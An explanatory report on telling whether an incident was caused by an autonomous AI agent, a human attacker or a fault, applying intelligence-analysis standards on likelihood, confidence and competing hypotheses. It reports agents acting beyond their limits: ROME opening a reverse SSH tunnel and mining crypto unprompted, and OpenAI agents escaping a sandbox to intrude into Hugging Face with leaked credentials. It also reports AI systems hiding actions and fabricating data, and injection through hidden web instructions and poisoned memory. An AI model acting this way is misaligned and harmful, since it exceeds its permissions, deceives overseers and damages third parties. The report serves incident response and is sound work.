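# Structured analysis and statements of confidence when attributing an incident to autonomous AI, a human attacker or a fault

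## Autonomous AI, human attacker or fault: the question and who must answer it

Attribution is a judgment about what or who caused an incident. On computer networks it used to mean deciding whether the cause was an intruder or a fault and, if it was an intruder, identifying them. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans tasks and carries them out by running code and using other software, add the possibility that the system did the harmful thing without anyone telling it to. Investigators may need days or weeks to settle which of these happened, but officials may have only hours to decide on a halt, an emergency order to stop or disconnect AI systems. Intelligence analysts have worked under similar pressure for decades, and they have procedures for weighing rival explanations and conventions for stating how sure they are.

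A case at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an autonomous AI, a human attacker or a fault caused an incident. Early one morning, the firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of violations from servers on which researchers were training an agent called ROME. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining. Axios later covered the case under the headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), but the cause was unclear at first. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the researchers initially suspected a badly configured outbound filter or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic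 coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting those actions, which no task prompt had requested. In one instance, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside machine reach back in past the firewall.

Suppose the same alerts had come at night from a power company whose services were failing, and an official had called to ask whether to halt the AI system. The first explanation, a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, would have been reasonable but wrong, and it would have made halting the system look pointless.

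### Three kinds of cause

The cause is autonomous AI when an AI system did the harm through actions that no person directed it to take. ROME's mining is one example. Another is the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve the exercises in a security test.

The cause is a human attacker when a person or group intended the harmful act, even if they used AI as a tool. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. The software carried out much of the campaign, but the cause was still a human attacker because people intended the espionage.

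A fault is a bug, a misconfiguration, a hardware failure or an operator's mistake, with no person or AI system pursuing the harmful act. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites, failed for about three hours. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a configuration file. The file then exceeded a size limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software crashed. The outage was a fault even though the file fed a machine-learning model that scores whether visitors are bots.

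Some cases are close to the border between two categories. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent that finds that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates to harassment, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service, and a browsing agent that starts leaking data after reading an instruction hidden in a web page. They class all three as unintentional harm because the agents' operators intended none. That suits their purpose of tracing agents to owners, but it is too coarse for deciding what to stop. The retention agent is a case of autonomous AI, and the price monitor is a fault. The browsing agent is a case of a human attacker, because someone planted the instruction, even though the agent's owner is innocent.

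An incident can have more than one kind of cause. For example, a software flaw can let an AI agent escape its sandbox, and the agent can then break into another system. The classification depends on what pursued the harmful act, so this incident is an intrusion by the agent rather than a fault, though the flaw is still worth repairing.

### Why the early signs overlap

Agents use the same accounts, networks and programming interfaces as people and, as Chocron and colleagues point out, leave many of the same traces. A criminal who logs in with a stolen password and an agent that logs in with one it found online can produce the same log entry. An agent's activity can also look like a fault. On 4 July 2026, a package server in OpenAI's research network became unavailable under heavy traffic from agents. The next day, responders found signs that something had taken over the server with administrator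 privileges.

Cloudflare made the opposite mistake and at first took a fault for an attack. A database query regenerated the configuration file every five minutes, and whether the file was good or bad depended on which part of the database cluster ran the query. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which Prince calls very unusual for an internal error. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down. Cloudflare hosts that page outside its own infrastructure, so some engineers inferred that an attacker was targeting both. Staff were already worried about a recent series of very large DDoS attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, and the intermittent failures and the status page outage both seemed consistent with another one. The team took a little over two hours from the start of its manual investigation to become confident that the file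 was the trigger.

Cloudflare and Alibaba both had trouble that came and went without an obvious schedule, caused by a fault at Cloudflare and an agent at Alibaba. An investigator who treats intermittence as a sign of an intelligent opponent will sometimes be wrong in each direction.

Human tampering can also be mistaken for autonomous AI. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study of poisoned shared memory, which means false entries in stored notes that several agents read. The effects looked like misalignment of the model itself. The survey attributes such errors to incident records that show only the agent's final answer or action and omit the memory, document or tool output that shaped it. Responders who make this mistake may restrict or retrain the model and leave the poisoned notes in place.

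The same possibility matters for ROME. The match between firewall timestamps and the agent's activity was strong evidence against an intruder unconnected to the agent, but much weaker evidence against someone who had tampered with what the agent was reading. To check for tampering, the researchers had to look at the prompts, where they found no request for tunnels or mining.

Nobody holds all the evidence at the start. According to Chocron and colleagues, the victim sees the harmful actions but not the model calls behind them, while the company that hosts the model sees the calls and the paying account but not what the agent does in the world. The first stages of a major cyber incident are also hard to tell from an everyday one, which RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* lists among the reasons such incidents are hard to plan for.

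### Which question "who did this?" is asking

Someone who asks "who did this?" may want to know whether the cause was autonomous AI, a human attacker or a fault. They may instead want the name of a particular criminal group, customer account or deployed agent. Or they may want to know who is responsible and should pay, face charges or make repairs. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

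Chocron and colleagues use "agent attribution" to mean identifying who runs an agent. In their method, an authorised investigator places a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, such as an odd reference code in a support message. The company hosting the model then searches its logs for the marker within a narrow window of time. A match identifies an account, but not whether its owner ordered the harm, set the agent up badly or lost control of it. The paper also leaves open who is responsible, since an operator who intended no harm may still have to answer for it.

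Investigators can also learn the kind of cause, at least in part, before they can name the person or system involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous agent system four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own models. The word "autonomous" described how the intrusion ran and did not by itself rule out a person who had launched the agent for that purpose.

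The decision to halt an AI system depends most on the kind of cause. Disconnecting the system can end harm that it is doing on its own initiative, whoever deployed it. But a human intruder who does not depend on that system keeps whatever access they have, and a corrupted configuration file goes on crashing servers. A halt can also hamper defenders. Hugging Face reported that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI tools, which a broad enough halt would have shut down.

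### Who must answer

The engineers on duty at the affected organisation face the question first. The AI model's developer joins them if there is reason to suspect the model, and government analysts and officials become involved if the harm is large or spreading. Few rules cover the government's role. The Future Society, a policy organisation, notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that the US has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

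Official definitions do little to separate the causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. That can include harm from an autonomous agent, a criminal using one or a software bug. A US Senate bill of September 2025 would define a loss-of-control scenario to cover systems that subvert shutdown and systems that behave unpredictably in ways harmful to humanity, according to the summary in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). A serious enough bug could meet the second description. An official reading a report filed under either definition would learn that something had gone wrong with AI, but not what caused it.

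The right response to an incident depends on its cause. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran four exercises in which current and former officials, analysts and researchers played a US National Security Council committee facing a lethal cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants saw the attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response if China was behind it, but wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks if the cause was a rogue AI agent. They could not do both, and they asked for faster attribution. They also looked for steps that would make sense whatever the cause, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

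*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar division in a planning framework. An AI system that intentionally undermines human control calls for deliberate escalation, because it will adapt to what responders do. Accidental loss of control, for example when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, calls for automatic circuit breakers. Both are failures of control over AI, so the framework applies only after someone has judged that the cause was neither an outside attacker nor an ordinary fault. Gruetzemacher describes verification as crucial and very challenging, but leaves it largely out of scope.

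### What intelligence analysis offers

When an autonomous AI or a human attacker may have caused an incident, engineers have to ask whether the logs were forged, which they seldom do when looking for a bug. A human attacker may plant false traces, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect findings in which AI systems concealed their actions and fabricated data. Intelligence analysts expect evidence to be incomplete and some of it to be deceptive, and they write for a reader who has to act anyway. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, those agencies inform decisions and do not recommend policy. In the same way, when a halt is being considered, the analyst states what probably caused the incident and how well the evidence supports that conclusion, and the official decides whether to stop the systems.

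The procedures are called structured analytic techniques. They are written, step-by-step methods that make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace them to Richards Heuer of the CIA and say they are meant to keep a team from settling early on one hypothesis and then gathering support for it. The Cloudflare engineers' reading of the dead status page is a small example of this mistake. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 on how people judge from incomplete and ambiguous information. One chapter describes analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst scores each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In the foreword, the former CIA deputy director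 Douglas MacEachin warns that expertise does not protect against errors of judgement and that experts' confidence can make them worse.

Congress made such advice an obligation in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, after two intelligence failures. US agencies had not put together the information they held on the attackers of 11 September 2001, and their estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was wrong. Fingar, who led the reform of analysis under the act, recalls in *From Mandate to Results* (2024) that the act set goals without explaining how to reach them, and that most of the practices it required were long-standing ones, repackaged. The new elements were common standards, joint training and regular evaluation of the agencies' work. The standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which also governs how analysts express uncertainty.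 ODNI dates the standards to 2007 and their revision to 2015.

### Four basic terms

A base rate is how often incidents of a given kind have a particular cause. When a kitchen smoke alarm goes off at dinner time, burnt food is a better guess than a house fire before anyone has checked, because burnt food sets off far more alarms.

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Wet roofs all along a street point to rain rather than a street-cleaning lorry, but a wet pavement fits both.

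Likelihood is the probability that a judgment is true, expressed in words or as a percentage. For example, "a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow" is a likelihood.

Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, and analysts state it as low, moderate or high. Two people may both put the chance of rain at 70 per cent, but if one studied satellite images and the other glanced out of the window, only the first has grounds for high confidence.

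On that first morning at Alibaba, an analyst could reasonably have called an outside intruder or a misconfiguration likely, but should have stated low confidence because there was little evidence beyond firewall alerts. A provisional judgment is an attribution that analysts issue during an investigation and expect to revise.

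## How US intelligence agencies state likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 binds only US intelligence agencies, so an AI developer or a power company can word its suspicions about an incident however it likes. But US national security officials read intelligence reports written to this standard, and they are likely to interpret "probably" or "low confidence" in a company's attribution the same way.

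ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, sets five general requirements. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available intelligence, and it must meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the agencies' word for professional method. The nine standards tell analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including any chance of deception;
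2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments;
3. keep information separate from assumptions and judgments;
4. assess plausible alternative explanations;
5. address what matters to the reader and what follows from the analysis;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message first;
7. explain whether and why a judgment differs from earlier ones;
8. make the most accurate judgments the information allows;
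9. use charts, tables or images where they help.

Some of these standards matter more when time is short. Readers must receive the analysis while they can still act on it, and the eighth standard says analysts should not avoid a hard judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A team that has some evidence about an incident but withholds any view until the investigation closes is therefore breaking the eighth standard. The seventh standard applies when the early view turns out to be wrong. Under it, Alibaba's researchers would have had to report that they now blamed the agent and explain what had changed their minds.

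ODNI has amended ICD 203 since 2015 but has not changed the wording of its uncertainty standard. One amendment, which followed an August 2022 memorandum, strengthened the office that hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. The latest requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards. Congress had called for such training in a December 2022 law that lapses after five years (reprinted in CustomsMobile's notes to the US Code). ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203 in April 2026, under a notice that the agencies' policies were under review.

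In *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (2022), Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin surveyed 108 intelligence professionals and found strong support for all of the standards. But it is hard to tell whether a given report meets them. ODNI has a scale for grading reports, and van Gelder, a member of a research project that tested it, writes that individual raters agreed poorly with one another, though agreement was reasonable when the researchers combined the ratings of three people who had worked independently. Some raters also thought the scale encouraged box-ticking, since it is easier to check that a report lists its assumptions than to work out whether they are the right ones.

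### The seven bands of likelihood

The second tradecraft standard covers uncertainty and has separate rules for likelihood and confidence. An analyst who expresses a likelihood in words must use a term from one of two sets of seven. The directive gives both sets the same percentages.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
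| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms, because a reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may look for a difference the writer did not intend. A report that mixes the sets must include a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale runs from 1 to 99 per cent, so it has no term for certainty.

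The bands are wide enough that "likely" covers both 56 and 79 per cent. An official deciding whether to order a halt might choose differently at those two figures. The standard does not prohibit analysts from adding a number to the word. Later experiments, building on the work of the CIA's Sherman Kent, tested how readers interpret such words with and without numbers.

The scale can also mislead when a question has three possible answers. Suppose analysts put autonomous AI at 40 per cent, a human attacker at 35 and a fault at 25. Autonomous AI is the leading explanation, but the correct term for all three is "unlikely". A report stating only that autonomous AI is unlikely to be the cause would follow the scale but badly mislead its reader. The analyst has to give all three likelihoods, or at least add that no other explanation is more probable. The fourth standard, on alternatives, supports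 this.

### What confidence adds

Confidence concerns the basis for a judgment. Under the directive, that basis may include the logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. Analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or scanty information, gaps in their knowledge, or the nature of the problem, and explain how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should list indicators, which are findings that would make them more or less sure. In an AI incident, one indicator might be a prompt that asked for the harmful action, which would shift suspicion from the agent to whoever wrote the prompt.

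The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Two invented attributions, from separate blackouts, show why. This is the first:

> The grid operator's maintenance agent probably shut down the substations without instructions from anyone. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one server's logs and we have not seen what the agent was reading.

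And this is the second:

> It is unlikely that the maintenance agent shut down the substations without instructions. We have high confidence in this judgment because we hold the agent's full prompts and model calls, and two teams have checked them against independent network records.

In the first blackout, the chance that the agent acted on its own is between 55 and 80 per cent, but the evidence for that estimate is weak. In the second, the chance is between 20 and 45 per cent, and the evidence is good. An official who heard only "low confidence" about the first agent and "high confidence" about the second could easily suspect the wrong one. If the analysts had put the first judgment in a single sentence, such as "we have low confidence that the agent probably did it", the reader could not have told whether "low" referred to the evidence or to the likelihood.

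The two statements also call for different next steps. After the first blackout, the obvious step is to request the agent's prompts, which might establish the cause. After the second, the investigators have already collected most of the available evidence, so the official has to decide whether a chance of up to 45 per cent is enough to justify a halt, which it may well be if another blackout would endanger lives.

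Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, though. A study by the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, illustrates this with two imaginary countries (released by ODNI under the Freedom of Information Act, 2024). "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", with moderate confidence, is a plausible judgment. The study calls the same forecast nonsensical if it says "almost certainly" with low confidence. If the evidence is poor, it is hard to see what could have made the analyst almost certain.

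An analyst can call something almost certain and still have low confidence in that judgment. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, gave President George W. Bush more or less this kind of judgment in 2007, about a Syrian reactor that he was sure belonged to a weapons programme. The combination can make sense because certainty does not have to come from evidence about the case at hand. A doctor can tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have a particular disease before running any test, because the disease is rare. Similarly, an engineer who knows that nearly all outages at a company are faults can call the latest one very likely a fault within a minute of the first alarm, before anyone has investigated it. The engineer should report both the likelihood and the lack of investigation, and a rule against combining high likelihood with low confidence would make that harder.

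### Low, moderate and high

ICD 203 does not define low, moderate and high confidence. The 2015 text mentions "high confidence" only as an example of a confidence level, in its rule against stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University study, which covers information up to April 2019, traces long-standing confusion to this lack of definitions. Most agencies adopted the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria for each. All of them gave the most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number and nature of the analysts' assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception.

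Suppose two agencies investigating an AI incident receive the same detailed server logs, which point to an agent acting on its own. One agency judges confidence mainly by the quality of its sources and reports high confidence. The other also considers the potential for deception, notes that whoever did the damage had the access needed to alter the logs, and reports low confidence. An official reading both reports would think the agencies disagreed about the evidence, when they had only applied different tests to it.

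The confusion between likelihood and confidence predates the 2015 directive. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in its sources, then dropped the scheme. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence levels without explaining them. In 2013, after senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that described confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, reflecting mainly trust in the sources. He also told the people preparing the President's daily briefing to state likelihood and confidence separately, and the 2015 directive included that rule. According to the study, the confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance about it in December 2018.

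The study also finds an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" for most reports. If so, the label carries little information even when everyone agrees on what it means. The study lists four options: keep the levels and write better guidance, rebuild them on a firmer footing, replace them, or leave things alone. It does not choose among them, and includes a request for colleagues' views. The uncertainty standard has not changed since 2015, so the criticism that it lacks definitions still holds, though individual agencies may have tightened their own rules since the study.

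Readers outside the agencies mostly see the definitions used by the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for all the agencies and explains its terms in them. In the declassified January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, high confidence generally means that a judgment rests on high-quality information from several sources, though it may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information has uncertain credibility or plausibility, that it is too fragmentary or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or that the sources may be unreliable.

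These definitions help, but the one for low confidence covers different problems. Investigators might have low confidence in an attribution because they have seen only a handful of firewall alerts, or because their millions of log entries all come from a server that the intruder controlled. A few more hours of collection could fix the first problem, but more entries from the same server would not fix the second. An official who reads only "low confidence" cannot tell whether waiting would help.

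### Splitting confidence into three

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, propose separating three things that an official would want to know and that a single confidence level mixes up: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the estimate, and how much new information could change it. They also object to some existing criteria, such as the number of sources, which DIA and the National Intelligence Council both use. They argue that one decisive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

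All three parts draw on second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the estimate itself. An analyst who puts the chance that autonomous AI caused an incident at 60 per cent may think the evidence clearly supports 60, or may think 40 or 80 would be almost as defensible. A plot of the analyst's belief across all possible estimates from 0 to 100 per cent would be bunched tightly around 60 in the first case and spread out in the second.

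*Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which a judgment rests on facts about the case instead of on what the analyst believed beforehand. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest measuring it, in principle, by how much the analyst's view would differ if they had started by treating every hypothesis as equally likely. For example, one investigator might begin by treating autonomous AI, a human attacker and a fault as equally probable, while another begins 90 per cent sure of a fault because most past outages were faults. If both end up near 80 per cent for autonomous AI after reading the logs, their judgments rest mostly on the evidence, but if they are still far apart, their judgments rest mostly on their starting assumptions.

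Two estimates can give the same probability but differ in reliability, as with the two forecasts of rain. In classical decision theory, this difference should not affect the choice, because the expected results of acting are the same. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it matters ethically and politically, since many people think it wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete justification. A halt could cut off hospitals and businesses that had no part in the incident, and their owners would want to know the evidence for it.

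The *range of reasonable opinion* is how far apart defensible estimates are. It can be wide even when the evidence is reliable. Climate projections, for example, are based on detailed simulations, but different models give substantially different answers. The range can also be narrow when the evidence is poor, if everyone shares the same strong assumption. Engineers who have only ever seen faults might agree at once that a new outage is a fault, but their agreement would be weak evidence that it is one.

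This is in some tension with Friedman and Zeckhauser's earlier article, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, where they argued that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single, clearer figure. The two positions are compatible if analysts give the range alongside the figure. An official who hears only "between 40 and 80 per cent" still has to guess which number to act on, whereas "60 per cent, with estimates in the team running from 40 to 80" gives the official a number to use and a reason to ask the people with the lowest and highest estimates what they have noticed.

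*Responsiveness to new information* is how much the analysts expect their estimate to change if they keep working. Unlike the other two, it depends on the time and resources available. For example, a log that would settle the question in a month can't inform a decision due tonight.

Suppose analysts estimate a 60 per cent chance that an autonomous AI caused an incident, and they are waiting three hours for records from the company that hosts the model. They expect the records to move the estimate either up to 90 per cent or down to 15. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current one, because if the analysts expected it to rise on average, they should have raised it already. There must therefore be a 60 per cent chance of ending at 90 and a 40 per cent chance of ending at 15 (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 15 = 60). If the decision can safely wait three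 hours, the records are well worth waiting for. If the analysts expected them to move the estimate only to 62 or 58, waiting would gain almost nothing, however poor the current evidence was.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people respond to these distinctions. In 2016 they gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three hypothetical decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each description gave one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart, and a short statement on each part of confidence. The researchers randomly made each statement favourable or unfavourable. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether leaders should approve the action, whether leaders should gather more information first, and whether the action would be ethically problematic or hard to defend in public.

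All three parts affected the answers. Responsiveness affected the wish to wait at least twice as much as it affected any other rating. Disagreement among the analysts mattered mainly when further work was unlikely to help. Average support for gathering more information was then 5.01 with substantial disagreement and 4.31 with little. When further work could change the estimate substantially, support was above 5 either way. On the central question of whether to approve the action, the evidence for an effect was weakest for reliability, whose effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

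In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three parts of their confidence in them. They gave all three the same rating only 17 per cent of the time, and their ratings differed between questions in consistent ways. People with no training can apparently tell the three parts apart.

These experiments show that readers take in the extra information that a single label would have hidden. They do not show that it leads to better decisions, since the scenarios had no right answers and a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real emergency. Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no real case in which officials had discussed all three parts together. But for a halt, there is a strong case for including at least the third part, because the official must often decide first whether to act now or wait, and cannot decide that from a label of "low" or "high"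 confidence.

### The UK's scales

British agencies also separate likelihood from confidence. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025), the government's public guide, describes a Probability Yardstick for likelihood and a set of Analytical Confidence Ratings, which come with explanatory statements. Analysts can use the yardstick for past, present and future events, and for whether a statement is true. This suits attribution a little better than ICD 203, which ties likelihood to the occurrence of "an event or development", because attribution usually concerns the cause of something that has already happened.

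The British rules on wording are looser. PHIA, the office of the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, tells analysts to use the yardstick but allows other probability terms if analysts define them. In its common standards, PHIA also asks analysts to separate judgments that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions, which covers part of what Friedman and Zeckhauser mean by reliability.

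The British yardstick has seven bands, like the American scale, but it leaves gaps between them and uses different terms near the middle. An estimate from 40 per cent to just under 50 is a "realistic possibility". If autonomous AI were the most likely of the three explanations, at 40 per cent, a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", while an American analyst would have to call it "unlikely".

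## Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step, and Bayes' theorem

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a way of comparing explanations on paper, which analysts have to do before they can call any of them likely or unlikely. It grew out of a dispute inside the CIA over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector whom some officers believed the KGB had sent to deceive them. James Bruce, a former CIA analyst, recalls in CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* that Heuer first found the thousand-page case against Nosenko persuasive, but later thought the case for him was better. Heuer came to think that both sides had argued like lawyers, choosing the evidence that suited them, and that analysts needed a method that made this harder.

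An invented incident shows how the method works. A company handles electronic prescriptions for 400 pharmacies. At one o'clock on a Monday morning its main database disappears, and the pharmacies can no longer fill prescriptions. The company uses AI agents to maintain its software, and several hospitals use agents from the same supplier. A day later, investigators have three pieces of evidence:

1. In the hours before the deletion, thousands of varied commands reached the company's network from rented virtual machines, each of which existed for only a few minutes.
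2. Some of the commands used credentials that an employee had accidentally posted on a public website months earlier.
3. Nobody has demanded money or claimed responsibility.

A health ministry official wants to know whether to halt the supplier's agents everywhere.

### Choosing the hypotheses

The first of ACH's eight steps is to list the hypotheses. Heuer recommends bringing together people with different backgrounds and collecting every suggestion before judging any. At the prescription company, the database engineers might suggest a bug in a cleanup script. The security staff might suggest an extortionist or a foreign saboteur, and the people who run the agents might suggest that one of them took a drastic shortcut. Someone should also suggest an agent from outside the company, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

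The list of hypotheses soon gets too long. Heuer thinks more than seven may be unmanageable and suggests grouping them. For a decision about a halt, grouping them by kind of cause makes sense, but the team then has to decide where mixed causes belong.

Suppose a misconfigured permission gave an agent access to the database, and the agent deleted it, unprompted, to clear an error. One engineer could file this under "fault" and another under "autonomous AI", and the same log entry would then support both hypotheses. Because the agent pursued the harmful act, the incident belongs under autonomous AI, and the team records the bad permission separately. The July 2026 intrusion had the same structure. OpenAI reports that its agents got out of their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a package server.

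A human attacker who uses an agent is hard to tell apart from an agent acting alone, because the agent could send the same commands in both cases. Heuer suggests merging hypotheses when little or no evidence distinguishes them, but the team should keep these two separate because a human attacker could continue with another agent after the first is halted. The agent's instructions would also distinguish the two hypotheses, though the investigators may not have them yet.

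Each hypothesis should be broad, not a detailed story such as "a bad permission let the agent out, it found a leaked password, and it deleted the database by mistake". In his chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer points out that if each of three events has a 70 per cent chance, the whole story has a chance of only about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A fourth such event lowers it to 24 per cent. But people tend to average the probabilities instead of multiplying them, so extra details can make a story seem more likely.

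The team also needs a residual hypothesis, "something else", for causes nobody has thought of. Heuer describes an experiment in which researchers showed experienced mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with seven branches ending in "all other problems". The mechanics estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch. A second group saw the diagram with three branches missing and should have moved all the breakdowns from those branches to "all other problems", but moved only about half. People who were not mechanics did much worse. A team that has missed a possibility is therefore likely to give the residual hypothesis too little weight.

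At the prescription company, the residual hypothesis might cover two unrelated events on the same night, such as an intrusion and a disk failure. It might also cover a security test that the company commissioned but forgot to announce. The testers would have meant to break in but not to delete anything, so the test does not fit neatly under any of the three main hypotheses.

When the team shortens its list, it should drop hypotheses that evidence has disproved and keep those that are merely unproven. Heuer's example is India's 1998 nuclear test, which surprised US agencies that had reported no indication India would test soon. In *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"* (2007), a talk to intelligence officials, Heuer explains that India had made little effort to hide its preparations in 1995 and 1996 and then cancelled under US pressure, so it had a good reason to hide them the next time. He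 argues that ACH would have made analysts consider this. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the question he wants analysts to ask is a good one: if the hypothesis were true, would we expect to see evidence of it? The prescription company's investigators may have no evidence that a person directed an agent, but that means very little if they have not seen the agent's instructions.

### Building the matrix

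In the second step, the team lists the evidence and arguments. Heuer includes missing evidence, as well as assumptions, because they often drive the conclusion. For each hypothesis, the analysts ask what they should see if it were true. If they don't see it, they ask whether it never happened, someone is hiding it or nobody has looked. The third item on the company's list comes from a question like this, because an extortionist would probably have sent a demand by now. This assumes that most attackers want to be heard, so the team should list that assumption too.

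In the third step, the team draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analysts take one item of evidence at a time and work across the row, marking whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. Heuer thinks analysts are more likely to misunderstand this step than any other, because people more naturally start with their favourite hypothesis and look for evidence that supports it.

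| Evidence | Fault | Human attacker | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thousands of varied commands from short-lived machines | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 2. Use of publicly leaked credentials | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 3. No demand or claim after a day | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| **Number of inconsistencies** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

The residual hypothesis has no column because "something else" does not predict any particular evidence. The team keeps it on the list and comes back to it if none of the others fits the evidence.

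The first item counts against a fault. A broken program can send thousands of commands, but it usually repeats the same few. Varied commands suggest that something is reading each result and choosing what to try next. An autonomous agent can do this, but so can a person with good scripts or an agent. Hugging Face reported a real case of this pattern, with many thousands of individual actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.

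The second item also counts against a fault, because a malfunctioning program does not normally go looking for passwords. But it does not help the team choose between a human attacker and autonomous AI, since either could find a password on a public website. OpenAI identified several outside organisations whose publicly exposed credentials its agents had used in the July attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes much of that intrusion to exposed credentials, and describes the speed and autonomy as new but not the techniques. An investigator who already suspects an agent could easily take the leaked password as confirmation, even though a human attacker would explain it equally well.

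The third item is only weak evidence against a human attacker. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, and activists want publicity, but spies and saboteurs have reasons to keep quiet. A bug would not produce a demand, and an agent trying to finish a task probably wouldn't make one either.

### Trying to disprove each hypothesis

In the fourth step, the team reconsiders the wording of the hypotheses and removes evidence that does not help to distinguish them. For example, the pharmacies' complaints are consistent with every hypothesis, so the team moves them to a separate list as a record of what it considered.

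In the fifth step, the analysts work down the columns and try to rule out hypotheses. Consistent evidence matters much less than inconsistencies, because analysts can easily find many facts that fit almost any reasonable explanation. Counting the inconsistencies puts autonomous AI first, a human attacker second and a fault last. Heuer calls such a ranking rough, because some inconsistencies are much more serious than others.

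The sixth step is to check how far the conclusion depends on a few items. Here, autonomous AI leads a human attacker by one mark, which depends on how the team interprets a single day of silence. If the attacker could be a spy, the team might change that mark to "consistent", and the two hypotheses would be tied. An official told only that autonomous AI came first would not know that changing one mark could remove its lead.

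### Evidence that someone may have planted

In the sixth step, Heuer also tells analysts to look for deception. He developed ACH partly for this purpose and taught it on a CIA course about deception in the 1980s. According to Bruce, one of the first students soon used it on a reported accident at Rabta, a Libyan chemical weapons plant. US analysts believed that an accidental fire had put the plant out of use, but the student concluded that Libya had staged the evidence to mislead them.

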